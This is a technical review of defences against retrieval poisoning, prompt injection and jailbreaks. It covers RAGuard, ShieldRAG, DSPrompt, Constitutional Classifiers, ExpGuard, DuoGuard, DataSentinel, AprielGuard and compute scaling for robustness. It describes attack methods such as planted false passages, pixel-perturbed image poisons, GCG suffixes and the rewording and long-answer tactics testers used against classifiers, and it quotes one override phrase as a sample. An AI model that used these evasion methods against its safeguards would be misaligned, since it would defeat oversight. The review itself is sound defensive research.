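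Suppose one of five passages claims that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, and the assistant repeats the claim. Without that passage, it gives a warning. If the two answers have a similarity of $s_i = 0.60$ and removing the passage lowers the uncertainty by 0.30, the false passage scores $0.40+0.15=0.55$. Removing any other passage hardly changes the answer, so $s_i$ is perhaps 0.98 and that passage scores 0.02. The filter drops the false passage, and the user gets the warning.

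Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on Natural Questions at poisoning levels of 10% and 30%, and attack success fell to zero at both. With zero successes in 69 questions, the true rate could still be a few per cent. The filter worked as well with the clean-trained retriever as with the adversarially trained one, so the protection in this experiment came from the filter, and adversarial training only improved ordinary ranking.

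The test conditions favored the filter, since at most one of the five passages was poisoned. Suppose an attacker plants two pages that make the same false claim about bleach. When the filter leaves out either one to score it, the other still supports the false answer, so both score close to zero. The filter may then discard a correct page that happened to affect the answer's wording. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's central weakness. It matters in practice because the standard PoisonedRAG attack plants five passages per question, enough to fill all five places.

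Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the procedure after each removal. That could work against two false pages if the first removal happened to take out one of them. With three, the first removal would leave at least two, each masking the effect of removing the other, and the scores would give no reason to remove a false page first. Removing up to two of five passages takes ten calls, and removing up to three takes thirteen. The released code includes this version, but they haven't reported results for it.

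Other defences that inspect the retrieved passages have similar trouble. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which controls how information from documents reaches the answer, reports that planted documents supporting each other got past its audit 70.3% of the time. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious clusters of passages, so it needs several poisoned passages to work well, while RAGuard's filter works best against a single one. *GuardRAG* may also remove honest pages by mistake, because they agree with each other too. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for an answer that recurs across influential passages, but can't determine whether the agreement is honest or malicious. A system needs information from outside the passages, such as who wrote them, to tell the difference.

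A correct page can also score highly if it is the only one with the answer. If a single official page gives the £150 hotel allowance, removing it changes the assistant's answer completely, so the filter may discard it. Kumar and colleagues link the loss of correct passages in their tests to this kind of mistake. With 30% poisoning and the adversarially trained retriever, the filter lowered the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%. The filter can also miss a small lie, such as a date that is wrong by one year, because removing the false passage barely changes the answer.

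### ShieldRAG: training on toxic passages

Toxic passages are easier to detect than false ones, because a reader can usually recognise abuse or a call to violence from the text itself. *ShieldRAG* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains a retriever to recognise toxic passages as well as relevant ones. It starts from Contriever and adds a small network that uses a passage's vector to estimate the probability $s(d)$ that the passage is safe.

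The training loss has two parts:

$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[y\log s(d)+(1-y)\log(1-s(d))\big].$$

The first part keeps ordinary ranking close to the original retriever's. For each query, the original retriever's scores for a set of candidate passages become a probability distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the new retriever's scores become $p_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The second part is the usual classification loss, with $y=1$ for a safe passage and $y=0$ for a toxic one. A toxic passage adds 2.30 to the loss if the network assigns it a 90% probability of being safe, and 0.11 if that probability is 10%.

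When a query arrives, the system ranks passages by

$$S(q,d)=u(q,d)+\lambda\,s(d),$$

where $u(q,d)$ is the relevance score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety. It also discards the most toxic passages outright. The safety estimate doesn't depend on the query, so ShieldRAG in effect adds a small content moderator that works from the retriever's vectors. That makes it fast, but it can't take the user's purpose into account. A historian looking for wartime propaganda may need a passage that the safety score pushes down.

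Labelled toxic text is scarce, so Yang and colleagues generate most of theirs. They take toxic examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and have GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless text on the same topic. They then fine-tune Llama-3-8B to turn the harmless versions back into the toxic ones, so that it can produce a toxic version of any clean passage. The retriever learns what the language models count as toxic from these examples. Because the clean and toxic versions share a topic, the safety network can't tell them apart by topic alone.

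The generator and the safety scorer then take turns training. The generator writes new toxic passages, and the scorer gives each one a confidence score for toxicity. The generator's next round of training gives the most weight to passages that the scorer only just recognised as toxic, which moves the generator towards subtler examples. The scorer then trains on the new output. Passages below a minimum confidence get no weight, because no human checks them and some might be harmless passages wrongly labelled toxic. This rule also discards toxic passages that the scorer misses completely, which are the ones the generator should produce under the min-max objective.

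The tests use two published attacks that differ from the training procedure. One plants passages built to rank highly for ordinary questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The other plants toxic passages aimed at particular queries or topics, and uses three datasets of toxic or adversarial text. Poisoned passages make up 0.05% of the corpus in the main tests. Without a defence, at least one poisoned passage reached the top five for 67% to 99% of the ordinary questions and 33% to 84% of the targeted queries. With ShieldRAG, the rate fell to 0% on all four question datasets and 2% to 3.2% on the other three. The correct passage reached the top five about as often as in an unpoisoned corpus; on Natural Questions, the rate was 29.7% in both cases.

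These effects are much larger than RAGuard's, and the success on outside datasets suggests the scorer learned more than the style of its own generator. However, the samples were fairly small, judging by the percentages, which are consistent with about 100 questions per question-answering dataset and 49 for one of the targeted sets. In another experiment, the share of queries with a poisoned passage ranked first fell from 8.0% with 2,000 labelled samples to 1.8% with 6,000, then rose to 5.7% with 10,000. Yang and colleagues read this as evidence that the method needs little labelled data, but the differences may also reflect variation between training runs.

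ShieldRAG describes no attack that tries to lower the toxicity estimate while keeping the passage relevant. An attacker who knew about the safety network would try that first, for example by making the same hostile claim in polite, academic language. A polite falsehood also isn't toxic. ShieldRAG might catch the page with false advice about bleach if the scorer recognised the advice as dangerous, but a toxicity score wouldn't lower the rank of a page that wrongly gives the hotel allowance as £500.

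### DSPrompt: training against an online attacker

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that retrieve image-caption pairs. An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly so that its vector moves towards the query's, then attach a caption with a false answer or an instruction. The attacker can run PGD directly on the pixels, as Mądry and colleagues did.

The retriever is CLIP, which places images and text in the same vector space. Liu and colleagues leave its parameters unchanged and train a few extra vectors, called soft prompts. They insert one at each layer in the first third of the network, two at each layer in the middle third and four at each layer in the final third. Each layer processes its soft prompts together with the ordinary input and then discards them, so they influence the result without lengthening the input to the next layer. The soft prompts add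 less than 1% to the number of parameters.

At every training step, an attacker builds new poisons against the current retriever. It first picks the caption $T$ most similar to the query from a pool of templates filled in with misleading content. It then takes 20 PGD steps to find the pixel change $\delta$ that raises the score most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.05}\;s_\theta\big(q,\,(I_0+\delta,\,T)\big).$$

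$I_0$ is the original image, and the limit of 0.05 allows each pixel value to move by about 13 levels out of 255. The retriever trains on two such poisons per query. Its loss is

$$L=L_{q\to d}+0.5\,L_{d\to q}+L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

$L_{q\to d}$ is the contrastive loss from the first section, with the poisons included among the irrelevant documents. $L_{d\to q}$ applies the same idea in reverse, training each document to match its own query better than other queries. $L_{\text{anchor}}$ is the squared distance between the new and original vectors of clean queries and documents, which limits damage to ordinary retrieval. The relevant document for each query is the one that the original CLIP ranked first, so training preserves that model's mistakes.

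The tests cover three attacks. PE-C moves an image's vector towards the average vector of a class, such as a type of place. GPA starts from random noise and builds images that match as many queries as possible. Clean-L moves an image's vector towards that of one target query while keeping the image consistent with its caption.

| Attack and dataset | Poison in the top three, no defence | Poison in the top three, DSPrompt | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, DSPrompt |
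|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PE-C, Places365 | 88.1% | 7.0% | 81.2% | 6.7% |
| PE-C, ImageNet | 88.8% | 5.4% | 62.7% | 4.4% |
| GPA, WebQA | 94.0% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 0.6% |
| Clean-L, InfoSeek | 100% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 12.0% |

The paper's text says the share of queries with a poison in first place fell to single digits on all four datasets, but its table gives 18% for Clean-L, which has only 50 target questions. The paper also describes the effect on ordinary retrieval as "near-lossless", but on WebQA the retrieved documents kept only about 70% of their original relevance, as measured by the unmodified CLIP, compared with about 99% in the PE-C tests.

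Liu and colleagues class PE-C as an attack seen in training and Clean-L and GPA as unseen, but all three optimise pixels by gradient and so belong to one attack family. Clean-L uses PGD to move an image towards a single query, almost exactly as the training attacker does, though with 300 steps instead of 20 and a slightly larger pixel limit. GPA differs more, because it starts from noise, has no limit on pixel changes and targets many queries at once. The good result on GPA shows that the defence carries over to another way of choosing the pixels, but not that it carries over to a different attack family. The captions also overlap, since one of the stock answers in training is "Sorry, I don't know" and the PE-C captions push the answer "I don't know".

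Liu and colleagues made their test poisons with the procedures from the original attack papers, and they report no attack optimised against the finished DSPrompt retriever. Zhong and colleagues found that poisons built for one text retriever rarely work on another, and the same may be true of images. Part of the improvement could therefore come simply from the retriever having changed. The developers could measure that part by training soft prompts on clean data only and running the same tests. An attacker who obtained the hardened retriever could also run 300 optimisation steps against it directly.

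DSPrompt removes similarity that comes from tampered pixels. In the first PE-C test, it lowered the poisons' average similarity to the query from 0.68 to 0.53, while the average for clean documents fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But if someone uploads an ordinary photograph of bleach and ammonia bottles with a caption saying that the two are safe to mix, the photograph matches the question without any tampering, so the soft prompts have no artificial similarity to remove.

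## Training content moderators on adversarial prompts

Because a moderator is an ordinary classifier, developers can train it directly on labelled attack prompts. This is difficult because people can disguise a forbidden request in many ways, such as by translating it or presenting it as code or fiction. Most developers collect as many kinds of disguise as they can before training. A few train the moderator against a generator that learns to evade it.

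### Building a training set from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the collecting approach in detail. The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject, in this case weapons of mass destruction.

The team starts with two lists in plain English, which it calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain chemicals. The permitted list includes the safe handling of everyday chemicals, so the classifier should allow a question about mixing bleach and ammonia. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Listing these trains the classifier to flag only requests related to chemical weapons.

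A language model with no training to refuse then writes prompts and answers for the items on both lists, and another model removes any refusals. Next, the team translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the surrounding instructions and applies known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original example's label. The team also adds a large pool of harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors.

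Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful, the output classifier's loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big).$$

$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual classification loss. Because the sum includes a prediction after every token, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. $L_{\text{next}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the standard next-token prediction loss and acts as a regulariser. At first, each prediction uses only the current token's score. Over the first three quarters of training, the team gradually replaces this with the highest score so far, because the system can't take back a decision to stop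 an answer. If the scores run 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, the last prediction is 0.3 under the early rule and 0.7 under the later one.

Finally, the team tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that catches the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false refusals. On real multi-turn conversations, the classifiers may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. The limit is 5% for single prompts and for a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

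This is mostly fixed augmentation. The disguises come from a list the team drew up in advance, and training doesn't search for prompts that the current classifier misses. An early prototype also learned from attacks written by a language model, but that model worked from descriptions of known jailbreaks. The team left such data out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden content, which made the labels unreliable. Between versions, people do respond to the classifier's mistakes, for example by adding permitted categories that an earlier version blocked too often.

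### Testing Constitutional Classifiers

The published results come from two systems with different strengths.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Language-model attacks in training | Yes | No |
| Main test | Human testers trying to break it | 5,681 prepared jailbreak attempts |
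| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than with no classifiers |

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

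The most successful testers mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts. Long answers exploit the grading more than the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so a developer who tested only the model would have missed the error.

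The human testing is good evidence about the prototype, but a moderator that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic isn't usable. Anthropic rebuilt it with the newer method and cut the false positive rate to about 1.74%. The rebuilt version also let fewer attacks through on a sample of prompts saved from the human test. But the testers had aimed those prompts at the prototype, so this result is weak evidence about what they would have found in the new version.

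The automated test measures robustness transfer more directly. It used disguises that were absent from the training augmentation, including some new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. No single disguise worked on all ten questions. The remaining successes are still a weakness if the attacker can keep trying. By the formula given earlier, 20 independent attempts with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

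However, the attacks were new only to the input classifier. The output classifier sees Claude's answers, which may look similar however the question was disguised. It did better on the new attacks than on the familiar ones. Anthropic suggests that some of the new disguises made Claude write poor answers that looked suspicious. The team tuned the thresholds on its jailbreak dataset and describes the held-out attempts as a subset of that dataset, so the test may not be fully independent of the tuning.

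Checking answers avoids part of the transfer problem, because an attacker who finds a new way to disguise a question still needs the forbidden information in the reply. The attacker can instead ask for the reply in code, so Anthropic trains the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the coded text means. This broader policy covers a whole family of attacks, but it also leads to refusals of some harmless puzzles.

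Ordinary traffic also understates the problem of false refusals, since few people ask about chemistry. The increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Among 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. These error rates would probably be acceptable in a household assistant but might not be in a chemistry department. Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to answer. Anthropic's 2026 successor reduces this overhead by first screening all traffic with a classifier that uses less compute.

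Anthropic also varied classifier size, the amount of training data and the range of disguises separately. Larger classifiers were more robust, and for input classifiers the gap between familiar and new attacks shrank as size increased. More training data also helped, and a wider range of disguises generally did too. This suggests that adding attack styles to a fixed augmentation list can improve resistance to styles that aren't on it.

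Classifiers built from a model with no safety training also did better than those built from one trained to be harmless. Anthropic thinks that earlier safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that conflicts with the written policy. For instance, a model might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

### Adding a few hundred attacks from one generator

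A much smaller addition can apparently help a moderator in a specialised field. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter moderator for financial, medical and legal text, where jargon can conceal a harmful request. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may want help with fraud, but a general moderator could easily miss that.

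The training set has 56,653 examples. Three language models from different companies labelled each one, and the team kept an example only if at least two chose exactly the same category of harm. On the team's own test set, the moderator's F1 score for prompts was 0.933, against 0.844 for WildGuard, the best of the existing moderators the team tested. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a moderator catches most harmful prompts without flagging many harmless ones. The training and test prompts came from the same pipeline, so some of this advantage may come from training on prompts similar to those in the test.

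The original training set included 270 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. To make a second version, called ExpGuard+, Choi and colleagues added 270 specialised jailbreak prompts written by AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that looks for persuasive ways to phrase forbidden requests. These additions make up less than 0.5% of the training data. The team then tested both versions on harmful prompts disguised by four methods.

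| Test attack | General approach | Source of the added training prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Finds and reuses jailbreak strategies | Yes |
| CipherChat | Puts the conversation into a cipher | No |
| FlipAttack | Reverses the order of text | No |
| GASP | Adds a readable suffix | No |

The original ExpGuard was only marginally better than WildGuard on specialised prompts. ExpGuard+ did significantly better than all the other moderators, in every case according to Choi and colleagues. If so, training on prompts from one generator improved resistance to disguises as different as ciphers and reversed text, which is a more distant transfer than that between types of token edit in retrievers.

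ExpGuard+ may have learned to react to the disguise rather than the harm. Choi and colleagues noticed that some other moderators flagged more harmful prompts after an attack had disguised them than before. They suspect that these moderators had missed the harm in the specialised language and then reacted to the disguise. The test counts only how many harmful prompts a moderator flags, so one that blocked every piece of coded or reversed text would get a perfect score for those attacks. Developers could check for this by disguising harmless prompts with the same four methods and counting the false refusals. They could also retrain with 270 undisguised specialised prompts to see how much of the gain comes from more examples in the field.

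### Training against a generator that learns

A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful for training as the moderator improves. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead train a generator and a moderator, DuoGuard, against each other. They did this mainly to make up for the shortage of safety data in languages other than English.

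The generator takes a labelled prompt and writes several new versions in a chosen language, with instructions to keep the label true. The moderator classifies them, and only the ones it gets wrong go into the training set. The team then retrains the moderator from scratch on the enlarged set. Meanwhile, the generator learns from pairs of its own outputs to prefer those that fooled the moderator over those that didn't. The process then repeats, so this is adversarial training in rounds. The objective is

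$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the moderator gives the correct label $y$ for a generated prompt $\tilde x$, and $p_\phi$ is the generator's distribution over prompts. The last term penalises the generator for moving away from its original distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty discourages unusual prompts and replaces the fixed set of permitted changes in the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

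For a given moderator, the best generator has a simple form:

$$p_\phi(\tilde x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$. A prompt the moderator labels correctly with 90% probability gets a weight of about 1.1, and one it labels correctly with 10% probability gets a weight of 10. If the original generator was equally likely to write either prompt, the new one writes the harder prompt nine times as often as the easier one.

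The same formula implies that this training will miss kinds of attack that the original generator almost never produced, even if the moderator handles them badly. Suppose the original generator would write a certain style of coded prompt once in a billion attempts. Even if the moderator gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1%, the weight is 1,000, so the new generator writes such prompts at most once in a million attempts, and they will probably never appear in training.

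Deng and colleagues prove that the generator and the moderator converge to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing on its own. The proof treats both as probability distributions that reach their best response in every round. Real neural networks learn from limited samples and may not converge.

Wrong labels are another risk. If the generator accidentally turns a forbidden request into a harmless one, the moderator may correctly allow it, and the procedure will count that as a mistake and reward the generator. Deng and colleagues use filtering and the model's own judgments of its data to keep training stable. ShieldRAG discards the examples that its scorer misses completely.

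Across six safety benchmarks in four languages, the half-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard beat moderators of similar size by more than 20% on average and larger ones by about 10%. It also ran 4.5 times as fast as the leading larger moderator in the comparison. The benchmarks, which include translations of English test sets, measure how well a moderator recognises harmful text. They don't measure how hard a moderator is to fool through repeated probing, so the gains aren't evidence that DuoGuard resists new attacks.

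*DataSentinel* (2025) applies a similar game to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the language model should treat only as data. Each round searches for injected text that best evades the current detector, then fine-tunes the detector to catch it. In tests with nine published attacks, seven user tasks and six language models, the detector raised close to zero false alarms and missed at most 7% of cases for any attack. The best earlier method, known-answer detection, asks a model a question with a known answer and checks whether the model still gives that answer when the suspect text is added. It missed up to 21% of cases for attacks built by optimisation.

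The detector also held up against three attacks that adapted to it, provided the injected text made the language model do a different task from the user's. A retrieved passage with an instruction to advertise a hotel instead of answering would meet this condition, but a page with the false claim that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix would not, because the assistant would still do the user's task and give the wrong answer.

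### New policies and new attacks

A moderator may recognise every disguised prompt and still apply the wrong policy. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested existing moderators on a written policy for financial services that differed from the general safety policies used in their training. The eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.77 under a familiar policy and 0.65 under the financial one, while the general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 0.83 and 0.81. In four of the paper's five comparisons between a moderator and a general-purpose model, the moderator did worse under the financial policy, apparently because it had memorised its old policy and made little use of the new one.

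Augmented Policy Training tries to prevent this by changing the policy during training. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input $x$ and keeps the label $y$. Here, the prompt stays the same, the policy $\pi$ becomes $\pi'$, and the label changes to match:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\pi')}\Big[L\big(\theta;\,\pi',\,x,\,y(\pi',x)\big)\Big].$$

The formula has no inner maximum because the training does not search for the policy on which the moderator would do worst. Instead, the team changes the policy in two ways. It deletes between one and five categories of harm at random, but always keeps at least one that a disallowed prompt violates. It also uses a language model to rewrite or add rules so that prompts the old policy allowed violate the new one, unless they are plainly harmless. For instance, a rule against personal investment advice might disallow a question about which shares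 to buy.

The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt is allowed.

| Model and training | Familiar policy | Financial policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no moderation training | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no moderation training | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 |
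| Gemma 2 2B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The benefit of Augmented Policy Training evidently depends on the model and the policy. The small Llama model improved a lot and matched the best of the larger moderators on the financial policy. For Gemma, the method mainly restored performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma also got worse on a test that mixes familiar and new categories, where it caught 74% of harmful prompts before any training, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% after Augmented Policy Training.

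Rewriting rules and deleting them were both necessary. Rewriting alone made the Llama model flag every prompt in the financial test, presumably because the rewrites only turned allowed prompts into disallowed ones. Deletion alone scored 0.77. Duplicating the original data to the same total size scored only 0.67, so the improvement didn't come from extra training examples.

Liu and colleagues did not study jailbreaks, and their method gives no particular reason to expect resistance to them. Applying a company's new policy on investment advice is a different task from recognising requests that employees have disguised by writing them in code. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other, so developers have to test them separately.

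### When the moderator reads retrieved passages

Unlike a prompt, a retrieved passage is written by someone other than the user, and it may target the user, the language model or the moderator itself. The system should usually drop a bad passage and answer from the rest rather than refuse the user. The correct label also depends more on context than it does for a prompt. For example, a company wiki page that explains prompt injection to new staff may quote the same words as a real attack, and a moderator that learned to flag those words would discard the page.

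*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to training for this than the other moderators discussed here. The model, from the software company ServiceNow, reads single prompts, passages, conversations and records of agents' work. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Its records can include tool calls, stored memories and messages to other agents, any of which may contain an attack.

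The AprielGuard model judges separately whether content is unsafe and whether it tries to manipulate an AI system. About 93,000 of its roughly 328,000 training examples are adversarial, and about 21,000 of those are otherwise safe. For example, an instruction to ignore all earlier text and say hello is manipulative but harmless. Separate verdicts suit retrieval because an injected hotel advertisement is manipulative but breaks no ordinary content policy. Training uses fixed augmentation with synthetic attacks, spelling errors, substituted characters and paraphrases. *AprielGuard* lists adversarial training as future work.

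On ServiceNow's own benchmark of 4,326 agent records, AprielGuard caught 91% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the records without one. The closest competitor by F1 caught 81% but wrongly flagged 62%. The comparison favours AprielGuard, since the same team designed the training data and the benchmark, and most of the competitors had never trained on agent records. AprielGuard caught fewer attacks, 84%, when asked to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

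The most relevant test uses 282 long texts of up to 32,000 tokens, including retrieval workflows, incident reports and conversations. The team hid harmful statements or injected instructions at different depths in about half of them. AprielGuard caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of the texts without one. The results don't separate retrieval from the other uses, so they don't show how well the model handles retrieved passages.

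That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. At the measured rates, if one in every 1,000 sets of retrieved passages contained an attack, the moderator would flag about 110 clean sets for each attack it caught. Splitting the text into shorter pieces doesn't necessarily help. If each piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the system acts on the highest score, 20 independent pieces give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

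None of this training directly addresses the changed verdicts that She and colleagues found when they attached harmless passages to a query. One way to do so would be to score each training prompt with and without harmless passages $d$ attached and penalise the difference:

$$L'=L(x)+w\big(P_\theta(\text{violation}\mid x,d)-P_\theta(\text{violation}\mid x)\big)^2.$$

If a forbidden request scores 0.7 alone and 0.4 with the passages, it falls below a threshold of 0.5, and the penalty is $0.09w$. This resembles the penalty on changed rankings that made rerankers more resistant to synonym swaps, and it needs no attacker, only passages that the retriever already returns. Developers would have to exclude passages that change the meaning of the request. For example, "Carry out the steps in this document" is harmless with a recipe attached but may be harmful with another document.

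## How training compute and model size affect robustness

Developers can try to make a moderator or retriever more robust by using a larger model or more adversarial training, and attackers can respond by searching longer. Testing whether extra compute helps developers or attackers more requires varying all three. Howe and colleagues did this for text classifiers, so their results apply most directly to moderators. Research on retrievers is much more limited.

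### The classifier experiments

Howe and colleagues used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Pythia is suited to comparing model sizes because every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with one that produces a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

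The six classification tasks were spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. None involves applying a written content policy. Judging harmlessness comes closest to moderation, but no model reached 75% accuracy on it before any attack.

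The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the input. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, as HotFlip does, and then tests 128 of them on the model. A second attack, BEAST, builds a 25-token ending one token at a time and needs only the model's scores. The third keeps drawing ten random tokens until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. An attack succeeds only if it turns a correct label into a wrong one, so mistakes on clean text don't count.

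### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task, so a developer can't assume that a bigger moderator is harder to fool. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

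The study also includes one test of generators, which write answers instead of labels. Howe and colleagues gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests with GCG endings, and here the larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers think this is because the chat models had already had safety training, and larger models may learn more from it.

Image models show a steadier trend. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), average attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random noise, masks and corrupted images, which are very different from attacks that search for a particular model's weak points.

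### Longer attacks

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues fit the relationship

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where $a$ measures how quickly extra compute pays off. Suppose $a=0.5$ and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the rate rises to 17% and then to 67%. The formula has no budget beyond which the attacker stops gaining. Success rose smoothly both before and after adversarial training, so a low success rate at one budget is no guarantee at a larger one.

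Each attack step takes more compute on a larger model, so raw compute would make large models look harder to attack even if the attacker needed the same number of steps. Howe and colleagues therefore divide the attack's compute by the compute used to pre-train the target. By that measure, larger models usually took more compute to attack, and $a$ was often slightly smaller for them. Exceptions included BEAST on spam, where extra compute improved the attack faster against larger Pythia models. The team corrected some of its figures by hand because a software error had undercounted the compute used on the largest Pythia model.

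### Fewer examples but more compute

Each training round uses 1,000 examples. At most 800 come from the pool of attacks, which grows by 200 a round, and the rest are clean. Recent attacks and those that cause the highest loss are more likely to be chosen. Howe and colleagues also increase the number of GCG steps per attack from 8 to 64 during training, because attacks with a fixed number of steps soon stop working on the hardened model.

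On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training, with 1,000 new attacks in total, cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. The test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as long as the longest attack in training. Further rounds cut attack success to below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, which makes them more *sample-efficient*. But they needed more compute to get there, so they were less *compute-efficient*. The usual estimate of training compute is

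$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (Finding the attacks costs extra, and that also rises with $N$.) If a model with ten times the parameters needs a third as many rounds, it uses about 3.3 times the compute.

Whether it matters more to save examples or compute depends on how the attacks are produced. When people write them, as in the experiment with violent fiction described earlier, examples are expensive, so a larger model may be cheaper overall. When a program generates them, compute is the main cost, and a smaller model may reach the same robustness for less.

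The comparison of sizes has a flaw, however. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, the team gave the largest Pythia model 5 rounds and the smallest 60. In round $r$ of $R$, the attack runs for

$$k=8+56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

steps. By round five, the largest model is therefore training on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the larger model's advantage per example may come from these stronger attacks, and so may some of its extra cost. Giving every model the same attack length in each round would separate the two effects.

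### Whether extra compute favours attack or defence

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the trend for each model is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A=c\,D_{\text{def}}^{\,s}.$$

Here $D_{\text{def}}$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, and $A$ is the attack compute that achieves 2% success after that training. The constant $c$ differs between models. The slope of the line, $s$, was below 1 for every model size in the study.

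If the slope were 0.7, for example, an attacker would need $2^{0.7}=1.62$ times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate after the developers doubled their training compute. An attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developers would have to multiply their own by $2^{1/0.7}$, or about 2.7. After ten doublings of training compute, the developers would be using 1,024 times as much as at the start, while the attacker would need only 128 times as much.

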